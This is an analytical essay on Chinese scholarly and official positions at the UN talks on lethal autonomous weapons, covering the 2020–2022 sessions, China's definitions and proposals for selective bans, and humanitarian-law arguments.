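# Chinese scholarship on the UN autonomous weapons talks, 2020 to 2022

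## The Geneva talks from 2019 to 2022 and China's official position

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a 1981 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They have not agreed on an exact definition or on whether such weapons need new law. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted the meetings between 2020 and 2022. Many states had hoped that a conference during that period would open treaty negotiations, but it ended without a decision to do so. Chinese academics wrote about the talks throughout these years, and their arguments are hard to follow without knowing what happened in Geneva and what China's diplomats had written.

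### The treaty, the consensus rule and the expert group

The CCW is a framework treaty, with the bans and restrictions on particular weapons set out in separate protocols. The protocol mentioned most often in the LAWS debate is the fourth, of 1995, in which states pre-emptively banned blinding laser weapons. China is a party to the Convention and all five protocols, as its *Working paper* (2025) points out. The paper also calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for discussing LAWS.

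CCW members decide by consensus, so one state's objection can stop a proposal that all the others support. This applies even to small matters such as choosing the chair of the LAWS talks, which members did for 2022 through a "silence procedure", in which a nomination stands unless somebody objects in writing.

Members review the Convention about every five years. At the Fifth Review Conference, in December 2016, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, open to all CCW members, which began work in 2017. Its first task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". In 2019 members added a second task, to work on the "normative and operational framework" for LAWS. That phrase could cover a treaty, a code of conduct or a manual of existing law, and states with opposite aims could all accept it. The group could not start drafting a treaty unless CCW members gave it a negotiating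 mandate.

### The eleven guiding principles

The group's main product before the pandemic was a list of non-binding guiding principles. It agreed on ten in 2018 and one more in 2019, and CCW members endorsed all eleven that November. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reprinted them in its yearbook. They are listed below by subject.

| Subject | Principles | Content |
|---|---|---|
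| Law | a, h | International humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, applies fully to LAWS. States should consider how the technology might help them comply with it. |
| Human responsibility | b, d | Humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. A responsible human chain of command must operate the systems. |
| Human–machine interaction | c | Interaction between people and the weapon, in various forms and at various stages of its life, should ensure lawful use. |
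| Weapons review | e | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. |
| Risk | f, g | States should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation, and should assess and reduce risks from design to deployment. |
| Civilian technology | j | Measures on LAWS should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. |
| The talks themselves | i, k | Policymakers should not attribute human qualities to the machines. The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. |

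The principle on weapons review restates a duty in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and lawyers call such a check an Article 36 review.

The list's omissions matter more for the later talks than its contents. It does not define LAWS or settle whether existing law is enough. Principle (c), the one added in 2019, does not specify how much human involvement a lawful attack needs or when it is needed. The omission was deliberate. According to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to any reference to human control in the new principle.

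States also dispute the debate's other basic term, "human control". It generally means that people keep some judgement over the use of force and some ability to intervene, especially when a weapon selects a target and when it attacks. At the September 2020 session, states converged on the view that human control is a means of complying with humanitarian law, that its proper form depends on context, and that it extends over the whole life of a weapon. A year later, most delegations wanted the phrase in the group's recommendations, while Canada, Israel and the United States, among others, opposed it. The alternatives were "judgement" and "involvement". The choice matters because "involvement" arguably covers a programmer who wrote the targeting software years before an attack, which few people would call control.

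States disagreed about what the principles were for. Finland and France thought governments could already put them into practice at home, whereas the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted further work on them first. The advocacy group Article 36 (2019), which shares its name with the treaty article, criticised France and Germany for presenting the principles elsewhere as a political declaration on LAWS.

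### The calendar, and whether China was there

Before the pandemic, states had agreed to hold 20 days of expert group meetings across 2020 and 2021 (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The dates below come mainly from Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* and its page for the 2021 sessions.

| Date | Meeting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22–26 June 2020 | First planned session | Did not take place |
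| 10–14 August 2020 | Second planned session | Did not take place |
| 21–25 September 2020 | Session in person and online | Went ahead without Russia |
| 2–6 November 2020 | Second session, new date | Did not take place |
| From 28 June 2021 | Informal online exchange | Discussion of written submissions |
| 3–13 August 2021 | Session in Geneva | First reading of the chair's paper |
| 24 September–1 October 2021 | Session in Geneva | Revised chair's paper |
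| 2–8 December 2021 | Session in Geneva | No agreed recommendations |
| 13–17 December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference | Ten-day mandate for 2022 |
| 7–11 March and 25–29 July 2022 | Sessions in Geneva | Report listing the options |

The online exchange ended on 5 July according to the 2021 calendar, but on 2 July according to *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* (Acheson, 2021), an editorial written just after the event.

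States also disagreed about how to meet during the pandemic. Most, including France and the United States, accepted online or mixed formats. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela complained of time differences and unequal technology, and Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of 2020, Bruun suggested that some states, particularly Russia, may have exploited the procedural dispute to halt the process. Russia did not attend the September 2020 meeting, and its objections also kept the 2021 online exchange informal.

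States do not seem to have counted the September 2020 week towards the two-year allotment of 20 working days, since the three in-person sessions of 2021 add up to exactly 20. In *Momentum towards a new legal framework*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots likewise called the August 2021 session the first formal one since August 2019. The claim that the group "did not meet" in 2020 therefore refers only to formal sessions, as delegates met for five days that September and discussed substance.

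Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* lists China among the 56 states that took part in the 2020 talks, down from an average of about 90 in earlier years. The speaker lists on Reaching Critical Will's page *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* show that China spoke seven times, at least once on each of the five days. It spoke in the general debate and on humanitarian law, the definition of the weapons, the human element, military applications, policy options and the group's recommendations. The lists don't include what was said, but Stop Killer Robots reported one Chinese suggestion, that states copy the protocol on blinding lasers. China had also submitted a written commentary on the guiding principles.

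There is less evidence of China's part in the online exchange of 2021. China submitted a written commentary beforehand, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, but Acheson's editorial mentions no Chinese intervention. China spoke again at the Geneva sessions in August, September and December, according to the lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In December it spoke on the 3rd and several times on the 7th, but it is not listed among the speakers on the 8th, when the group gave up on a substantive report.

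### The Sixth Review Conference

By then most states that had taken a position wanted new law. In a briefing paper of 1 December, Human Rights Watch (2021) counted at least twenty individual states in favour, as well as the Non-Aligned Movement, and named India, Russia and the United States as the chief opponents. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has an interest in the count, but Bruun's account of the year for SIPRI, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, describes much the same division.

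Among the opponents, the United States promoted a voluntary code of conduct. Russia held that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and would accept at most a manual or compendium of that law.

The chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a two-step compromise. States would first adopt a political declaration recording what they had agreed so far, and then a mandate to work towards an "instrument" on these weapons. India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration was premature. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought a declaration that only repeated the guiding principles would be too weak. Some delegations, including the United States, worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia and India preferred simply to renew the 2019 mandate.

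On 8 December the group agreed on only a few paragraphs, which made no recommendation about its future. Many delegations regarded Russia as a significant obstacle. The substance of the discussions went into a summary under the chair's name alone, which carries less weight than an agreed text. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the summary set out four options side by side: a binding instrument, a political declaration, a compilation of existing law and good practice, and no further legal measures.

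Informal consultations then produced a compromise, which states adopted at the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) quotes it in full. The group was to meet for ten days in 2022 and to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. Treaty supporters could cite the reference to protocols, but the decision did not instruct the group to negotiate, and most delegations had wanted 15 or 20 days of meetings. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, complained in a joint statement, saying that members should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". The 2022 sessions changed little. In July the group again listed options, from binding instruments to no further legal measures, and recommended continuing its work.

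China's place in this division is harder to determine than Russia's or America's. Bruun lists it among the states that had recommended a legally binding instrument, while Human Rights Watch puts it among those that offered no clear view on whether existing law was adequate. These descriptions are compatible because a government can favour a treaty on a very small class of weapons and stay vague about all the others, and China's own papers fit that pattern.

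### China's papers of 2018, 2021 and 2022

In April 2018 China gave the expert group a paper that defined LAWS by five features:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload, and has the means, to kill.
2. Full autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
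5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what people expect.

The US national security site Lawfare called this characterisation very narrow. If a weapon must have all five features to count as a LAWS, the definition excludes an attack drone with an abort command, a missile that chooses its own targets but attacks only radar stations, and any system whose software stays fixed after it leaves the factory. It is hard to name a weapon with all five features that a military might plausibly want. A weapon with the fourth feature would already be unlawful, because humanitarian law forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* also describes the definition as "somewhat narrow", but notes that China still endorsed a legally binding instrument.

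On 13 April 2018, days after the paper appeared, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban would cover only their use. States could still develop, build and stockpile them. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that the Chinese air force announced a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. Because China stated the restriction to use openly, it is better evidence of intent than the shared date, which proves little.

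China issued the second paper on the opening day of the Sixth Review Conference. Xinhua (2021) reported that Ambassador Li Song presented it as China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) urged major powers to use military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It said that weapon systems must be under human control, that people must be able to suspend them at any time, and that a human is always finally responsible. It also called for "tiered and categorized" regulation and objected to technology barriers that governments justify by national security, which concerns export controls more than humanitarian law.

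States had come to Geneva that week to decide what to do next about LAWS. In its paper, China proposed dialogue leading to a "universal international regime" for military AI as a whole. It did not use the term LAWS or mention the five features, and it did not request a protocol or a negotiating mandate. The text supports reading the proposal either as a wider ambition or as a way to avoid the decision on LAWS.

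In July 2022 China returned to the weapons themselves with its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposed two classes. "Unacceptable" systems have the same five features as in 2018, described in nearly the same words, and states could ban them with a legal instrument modelled on the blinding laser protocol. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous but stay under human control, allow people to suspend them at any time, and comply with the basic rules of humanitarian law. Each country would choose its own measures to regulate these. The scheme resembles the selective ban that Long Kun and Xu Nengwu of China's National University of Defense Technology proposed in 2020.

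China's 2022 paper clarifies that unacceptable systems are those "with all of the five characteristics". This leaves some weapons clearly in neither the unacceptable nor the acceptable category. For example, a weapon that attacks only tanks but cannot be recalled after launch lacks the fourth characteristic, so it is not clearly unacceptable, but nobody can suspend it, so it is not acceptable either. China described its list as open to additions and invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which might eventually resolve such cases. It also called a definition the key to negotiating any practical controls, whereas Chile had argued in 2021 that states could leave the definition until treaty negotiations began. Under a consensus rule, a state that insists on a definition first can hold up everything that comes after it.

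### Who writes about the talks in China

Chinese writing on these questions comes mainly from military universities, university law schools and university think tanks. Long and Xu, who work at a military university, published their plan in *Global Review* (国际展望), a Shanghai journal of international affairs. International lawyers in the law schools write about whether existing humanitarian law is enough, largely in law journals. The main think tank is Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS), which also publishes its own reports, including a glossary of military AI terms that cites the government's 2022 paper.

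## Long Kun and Xu Nengwu's plan for arms control, 2020

Long and Xu's plan appeared in the second issue of *Global Review* for 2020, a few months before the pandemic first stopped a session of the talks. They wanted CCW members to add a protocol banning weapons that kill without any human control, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. They also advised the Chinese government on how to pursue such a protocol and what to do if the talks failed.

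The Office for International Military Cooperation, which handles the Chinese military's foreign relations, funded the work. The article is advice to the state from within the military system, and it openly weighs China's interests. The funding does not make it official policy, however, and China's diplomats had published their own definition of LAWS two years earlier.

### The authors' earlier work

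Xu and Long had already described the Geneva talks in a 2019 article in 国际安全研究 (*Journal of International Security Studies*), where they sorted the arguments into technical, ethical, legal and military disputes. The technical disputes include whether software can tell a farmer with a rifle from a fighter. The ethical ones include whether a machine should ever take a life, and the legal ones include whether existing humanitarian law is enough. The military disputes concern what the weapons would do for the states that own them and how they would affect the balance between rivals.

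Separating the disputes is useful because each would need a different solution. Better sensors might resolve much of the technical concern but not the ethical one. A treaty could formally settle the legal question without reducing military interest in the weapons.

Liu Yangyue, a colleague at the same university, had drawn a gloomier conclusion from a similar analysis. *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance* divided the debate into concepts, ethics and security. Liu thought that moral unease about killing by machines was the main force behind arms control, but that the strategic incentives to build the weapons made major powers less willing to accept a substantial agreement. Liu therefore called the prospects for a concrete control regime "dim" and recommended non-binding norms, or soft law, whereas Long and Xu proposed a treaty despite seeing much the same difficulties.

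Their account of autonomy draws on *Army of None*, a 2018 book by Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS. As a master's student, Long had reviewed the book with Zhu Qichao, who headed a military strategy institute at the university, in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"). Zhu and Long (2019) took the book's central question to be whether people should hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. They thought Scharre's position had its limits but recommended the book as a useful reference.

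Scharre's book classifies weapons by the human operator's role. With a person "in the loop", the weapon waits for approval before it attacks. With a person "on the loop", it attacks by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With the person "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. Most of the disagreement over what to ban concerns the last two.

### Four obstacles

Long and Xu found four obstacles to an agreement: disputed concepts, unequal political will, the weapons' military appeal, and practical problems that would remain even if states wanted a deal.

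The conceptual dispute is about how many weapons the talks cover. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave the best-known broad definition in a paper for the 2016 meeting, *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* ("Views of the ICRC on autonomous weapon systems"). The definition covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The ICRC acknowledged that its definition includes some weapons already in service and saw this as an advantage, because states could then judge real systems instead of imagined ones. It also noted that other participants preferred a narrow definition, mainly to single out the weapons of greatest concern.

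This obstacle remained in March 2026, when the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) listed the characterisation of LAWS among the fundamental divisions in the expert group. Delegates had long disagreed over whether identifying a target is one of the critical functions. They were beginning to agree that it is, but were now arguing over exactly how to include it.

Political will varies because states have different stakes. A country with no prospect of building these weapons gives up nothing by banning them and gains some protection from those that could build them. A country with a strong defence industry stands to lose more than it gains from a ban, and under the consensus rule it can block one on its own.

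The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, showed how much this matters. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last two days, its supporters gave way on one phrase after another. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 on Saturday morning both were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but a report from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), supports the main point that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers left open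 whether any future measures will be binding.

Long and Xu use "military temptation" to mean the appeal of the weapons themselves. An autonomous drone can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, and it can react faster than a person at a screen. A state that renounces such drones runs a risk if its rival cheats, so each may prefer to build them even where both would be safer if neither did. The weapons appeal to China too. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) described significant investment by the Chinese military and defence industry in robotics, swarming and other uses of AI. This work built on existing strengths in missiles and uncrewed vehicles, though Kania found it hard to judge how sophisticated the results were.

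The practical problems are telling weapons apart, assigning blame and verifying compliance. All three are hard because autonomy lies largely in software. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and warhead even if only one needs an operator's approval to attack. An inspector would learn little from the hardware, and few governments would let a foreign inspector read their targeting code. Even if an inspection were honest, the next software update could make its findings out of date.

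Blame is hard to assign when such a weapon kills the wrong people. The commander may not have foreseen the attack, and the programmer may have written the code for other conditions. Three of the eleven guiding principles bear on this problem, but Long and Xu mention the principles only in passing. A fuller discussion would have helped them, because the principles were the only text on human responsibility that every state in the talks had already accepted.

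### The selective ban

Long and Xu propose a "selective ban" (甄别性禁止). States would prohibit weapons that kill without any human control, regulate the others, and set out these rules in a new CCW protocol with provisions for verification.

The proposal is a sensible answer to the first three obstacles. If a ban covers only the most extreme weapons, states need to agree only on where human control ends, without settling where autonomy begins. Powers with advanced militaries would also give up less. The CCW already has a roughly similar protocol, which bans blinding lasers but allows lasers for range-finding and guidance.

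The plan does less to solve the practical problems. The word 甄别 means to screen or to tell apart, so the ban depends on a step that Long and Xu list as an obstacle. The protocol on blinding lasers is also an imperfect precedent. It has no inspection system, and it prohibits a weapon designed to cause a particular injury, whereas a protocol on LAWS would prohibit a relationship between a weapon and its operator, which can change during a mission.

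Verification is harder still under a narrow ban. A state accused of fielding a forbidden weapon could reply that an operator can stop it. To disprove this, an inspector would have to show that the weapon has no working abort command or that crews disable it in wartime. Under a broad ban, evidence that the weapon chooses its own targets would be enough. So a narrow ban may be easier to agree on but harder to enforce. Inspectors might avoid part of the problem by examining records of individual attacks instead of the weapons, but a military at war is unlikely to hand over such records.

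The CCW still has no protocol on LAWS, which fits Liu's forecast better than Long and Xu's hopes. But soft law has made little more progress. After 2019 the expert group struggled to add anything substantial to the guiding principles, and the instrument that states agreed to elaborate in 2026 has no settled content.

### Advice to China

Long and Xu advise China to work through the United Nations, promote a narrow definition of LAWS, protect civilian AI, and develop military AI in case the talks fail.

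In practice, working through the UN means working through the CCW, where the major military powers are present and China can block a text it dislikes. Protecting civilian AI was already an agreed aim under the guiding principles. The concern is reasonable, because the software that lets a delivery drone avoid a power line has obvious military uses, and a treaty that controlled it as weapons technology could do considerable economic damage. The advice also suits China because it objects to foreign export controls.

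Preparing for failure fits less well with the rest of the plan. It is prudent for a single state, because a government that disarms under a treaty nobody else signs weakens itself for nothing. But if every government prepares this way, each gives the others a reason not to sign. Long and Xu describe this as an obstacle and then recommend that China allow for it by building weapons. Perhaps no adviser to a major power could recommend anything else, but the advice makes failure somewhat more likely.

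Long and Xu praise the Red Cross's broad definition of autonomous weapons but advise China to promote a narrow one, partly because it suits the national interest. A selective ban forbids some weapons and regulates others, and the regulated part needs a broad definition. If the treaty defines LAWS narrowly, most autonomous weapons fall outside it, and nothing in it obliges states to regulate them. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a broad definition may be better for studying the weapons and a narrow one for banning them.

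### One munition under three tests

A hypothetical weapon shows how much the choice of definition matters. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2023) say that loitering munitions, for example, could qualify as autonomous weapons, and note that militaries are reportedly using more of them.

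Suppose a crew sends a weapon to patrol a valley for an hour. Its software, fixed before launch, searches for armoured vehicles, picks one and attacks it without human approval. An operator watches a video feed and can recall the weapon until a few seconds before it strikes.

Under the ICRC's definition, this munition is an autonomous weapon even though a person can recall it, because it searches for, selects and attacks its target without needing human intervention.

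Long and Xu's selective ban would prohibit only weapons that kill without any human control. A weapon whose operator can call off the attack would be legal but regulated, because the operator has some control.

China's five features, which the glossary from Tsinghua's CISS reproduces, give a similar result:

- **Lethality:** yes, the warhead can kill.
- **Full autonomy:** probably not, since a person supervises the mission and can intervene.
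- **Impossibility of termination:** no, because the operator has a recall command.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** no, as the software looks only for armoured vehicles.
- **Evolution:** no, as the software does not learn during the flight.

The munition has one of the five features, or two if a supervisor who watches without intervening does not count as a human in control. It is therefore not "unacceptable". It would be "acceptable" if it also complied with humanitarian law and if watching a screen counted as human control.

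Now take away the recall command, or let the enemy jam the link that carries it.

| Version of the munition | ICRC definition | Selective ban | China's 2022 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can recall it | Autonomous weapon | Regulated | Probably "acceptable" |
| It has no recall command | Autonomous weapon | Banned, unless orders given before launch count as control | Three features of five, so in neither class |
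| It has a recall command, but the enemy jams the link | Autonomous weapon | Unclear | No longer "acceptable", but not clearly "unacceptable" |

Long and Xu's scheme resembles their government's because both ban an extreme class of weapons and regulate others, but the two differ on the middle row, a weapon that nobody can stop once it is in the air. Long and Xu's selective ban covers this weapon because it is no longer under human control. China's official ban would cover it only if it also killed indiscriminately and evolved beyond expectations. On this reading, the scholars' ban is wider than the official one, but that depends on what counts as control. If choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target is enough, hardly any weapon lacks human control and the selective ban covers almost nothing.

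The resemblance is not evidence that the article influenced the 2022 paper. China had published the five features in 2018, before either of Long and Xu's articles, and other governments were also discussing schemes that prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest.

Jamming is the more serious problem for any test based on recall. A protocol could resolve the case in the last row by requiring a munition to break off its attack whenever it loses contact with its operator. But that would remove one of the main reasons to build an autonomous munition, which is that it can keep working without radio contact.

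### The charge of deliberate ambiguity

Some foreign analysts think China's narrow definition is a tactic. The 2018 CNAS commentary used the phrase "strategic ambiguity" in its title, and Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, makes the case more fully in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Mako argues that requiring all five features at once lets China advocate humanitarian principles while keeping nearly every weapon its military might want, including those with a person only "on the loop". China also supports a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", which Mako takes to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. China discloses very little about its Article 36 reviews of new weapons, though Mako adds that other major powers are not much more open.

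Long and Xu's case for a narrow definition can serve as a reply to critics abroad, although they wrote it to advise Beijing. A ban based on the Red Cross's terms would cover weapons that armies already own, and the owners would block it. A narrow ban would restrict less, so it has a better chance of consensus. It would also cover the weapons that most people find hardest to defend. The benefit to China is not an objection in itself, since states rarely propose treaties that harm them.

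The reply works better against one part of the charge than the other. The five features are narrow but not especially ambiguous, because a weapon that lacks even one of them is outside the forbidden class. Adding features would make that class smaller still, so China's statement that the list is open to additions offers little reassurance. It remains unclear how much supervision amounts to human control and when conditions will be ripe, and a narrow definition settles neither question. Mako makes the official scheme sound somewhat looser than it is. He writes that weapons without all five features need only "appropriate" human involvement, but according to the text in the CISS glossary, people must be able to halt an "acceptable" system at any time.

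The claim that a narrow ban is easier to agree on is also open to doubt after November 2026. According to Løvold, the head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If so, the breadth of the definition was not the obstacle, and a five-feature ban might have failed as well. It is hard to be sure, because the proposals before that conference were much broader than the ban in China's paper, and nobody tested one that narrow.

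China's definition would leave its military almost entirely unrestricted, but it is harder to establish whether its diplomats intend this. An honest attempt at a modest treaty could produce the same text as a delaying tactic. Long and Xu's article does show that at least two scholars in the military system saw that a narrow definition would benefit China and recommended it partly for that reason. They said so in a public journal, which makes deception seem less likely.

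## Chinese lawyers on existing law and a new treaty

Three Chinese lawyers, Li Qiang, Xie Dan and Pan Kun, wrote about lethal autonomous weapons systems shortly before and after the pandemic years. They agreed that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons but disagreed about how much new law states need. Li and Xie wanted a new convention. Pan thought existing law could deal with most autonomous weapons if states reviewed the weapons better, and wanted new treaties on only two subjects.

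Li and Xie, who work at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, set out their view in *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law* (2019), a post on the ICRC's blog. The ICRC's contributor pages, *Qiang Li* and *Dan Xie*, list Li as an adviser to the Chinese air force on "lawfare", the use of law as a means of conflict, and Xie as a former judge of the military's highest court. Pan, a doctoral student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote *Study on the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons by international law* (2023), which a journal of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics put online that March. Three writers at two universities are too few to show what Chinese lawyers as a group believed.

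### The rules an attack must satisfy

Long and Xu's 2020 article also analyzes autonomous weapons under five legal rules: distinction, proportionality, precautions in attack, the protection of people out of the fight, and the Martens Clause. All five appear in Additional Protocol I, to which China is a party, and each raises a different difficulty for a machine.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. A sensor can recognise the outline of a tank, but fighters are much harder to recognise. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are taking part depends on what they are doing and why. A man digging beside a road at night may be laying a mine or clearing a drain. Li and Xie doubt that a machine could identify a person's willingness to fight.

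Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an ammunition lorry stops beside a clinic. Software might estimate fairly well how many patients a strike would kill, but it would also have to judge the value of destroying the lorry, which is high just before an offensive and low once the enemy has started to withdraw. A commander could set a limit on civilian deaths before launch, but the battle might change while the weapon was in the air. In their 2016 *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*, China's diplomats called autonomous weapons incapable of proportionate decisions and doubted that they could distinguish between targets.

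An attacker must also take precautions, including checking the target, choosing the means that will do civilians the least harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can call off an attack by a weapon that has no recall command. Li and Xie place the duty of precaution on programmers as well as users, which is sensible because programmers decide what the weapon will treat as a target. But Article 57 of the protocol places several of these duties on people who plan or decide on an attack, and a programmer who finished work years earlier hardly fits that description.

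It is illegal to attack soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If a soldier raises his hands to a drone, its software has to recognise the gesture at a distance, perhaps through smoke, and tell it from a trick. A wounded man who is crawling may be trying to reach cover or a rifle. Human soldiers also misjudge these situations, but they can shout an order and see how the man responds.

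Under the Martens Clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the 1899 Hague conference, civilians and fighters keep the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about how much this adds. If the clause by itself can make a weapon unlawful, a machine that kills people could be illegal even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The clause changes very little if it only restates that customary law still applies.

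### People and objects as targets

Long and Xu suggested that states ban systems aimed at people and be more lenient with those aimed at objects. This would avoid several difficulties. A tank is a military object whatever its crew intends, and software attacking one does not have to judge whether its target is wounded. The crew can still surrender, however, and a strike on a tank in a market street raises the same question of proportionality as a strike on a soldier there. Many objects are also military only because of how people use them, such as a house with a sniper at the window.

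About a year later, the ICRC (2021) recommended binding rules with a similar split. States would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. States might, for example, use them only where there are no civilians, and human supervisors would have to be able to intervene and switch them off in time. These limits protect civilians more than the split alone, because a weapon that targets tanks for an hour in an empty desert rarely encounters the market-street problem.

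The split between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects fits poorly with Long and Xu's own selective ban, which depends on human control. The selective ban would allow a drone that hunts people under a supervisor who can stop it, but a ban based on the target would not. An anti-tank munition that nobody can recall would be allowed under the target test and prohibited under the selective ban. States could ban weapons that fail either test or, more narrowly, only those that fail both. This choice does not arise under China's official definition, because none of its five features depends on whether the target is a person or an object.

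### Li and Xie's convention

Li and Xie thought the main gap in existing law concerned how people make the weapons. The more autonomy a weapon has, the more its lawfulness depends on its design and code, but most of the rules above regulate the conduct of an attack. Their convention would set design standards and hold states responsible for the programming of highly autonomous weapons and for making or transferring AI weapons in breach of international law. They also wanted states to provide designers and programmers with legal advisers.

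The post names the CCW and its protocols, and the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, as models. States negotiated the mine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW, and China has joined neither, so the suggestion is bolder than it looks. The post does not mention the expert group or the guiding principles, ten of which existed by then, but it shares one of the principles' main ideas, that people cannot escape responsibility by blaming a machine's error.

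Li and Xie write that many Chinese researchers place primary responsibility for a wrongful strike on the weapon's users. If the weapon was fully autonomous, they would hold the commanders and officials who decided to use it criminally responsible for any serious violation. They base users' responsibility on Article 35 of the protocol, under which a party's choice of weapons is "not unlimited". That is a weak basis for a criminal conviction, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a commander whose weapon had passed all its tests may have had no reason to expect the strike. Still, commanders who know they will be held responsible for the machine's mistakes have a reason to use it cautiously.

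They also call for a total ban on highly lethal AI weapons, arguing that a machine cannot understand what the right to life means. They concede that this argument may not persuade, since it is ethical rather than legal. They may be conceding too much, because their own test for new weapons includes the Martens Clause, which brings humanity and public conscience into the law. If the clause has independent force, their ethical argument is also a legal one.

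### Pan Kun's two agreements

Pan thinks that a full ban is hard to achieve and that the case for it is insufficient. He argues that LAWS are legally just weapons, distinguished by their use of AI. In his view, states should not put AI into a weapon that is already illegal, such as a biological weapon, but may put it into a legal one if they improve their weapons reviews. Under this approach, a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself would apparently be lawful if it passed review, even if nobody could recall it.

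Pan would add treaties on two matters where he thinks national security and constitutional limits justify them. One is a "rebalancing" agreement on AI upgrades to nuclear weapons. The other would prohibit fully autonomous AI in the supreme command of the armed forces. The article's abstract only outlines these reasons. National security might justify the first treaty because, if AI helped one nuclear power find another's missile submarines, both might prefer limits to an arms race. Constitutional limits might justify the second because constitutions generally give supreme command to a person or a group of people, so a government that handed it to software might break its own law.

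Neither treaty would do much about the weapons that states discuss in Geneva. The CCW covers conventional weapons, so a nuclear agreement would need another forum. A rule about supreme command would not affect a drone at the front. The abstract does not mention the expert group or the guiding principles.

Pan's doubts about whether states would accept a ban look well founded so far, but Pan's nuclear agreement would also need the consent of the powers that resist a treaty on LAWS. Poor prospects also do not show that a ban lacks justification, a claim that needs separate support. The international lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen (2021) offered some in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, arguing that a ban is premature because nobody yet knows whether these weapons would protect civilians better or worse. This is a fair reply to people who oppose the weapons because they expect them to make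 mistakes, but it does not answer those who think a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is.

### How an Article 36 review works

Pan's scheme depends heavily on weapons review. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, quote the rule in full. The duty to check a new weapon's legality begins while a state is still studying it, and the state must look for prohibitions that apply "in some or all circumstances". Li and Xie divide the review into four questions:

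1. Does a particular treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, prohibit the weapon?
2. Would it cause unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
3. Is it likely to have indiscriminate effects?
4. Is it compatible with the Martens Clause?

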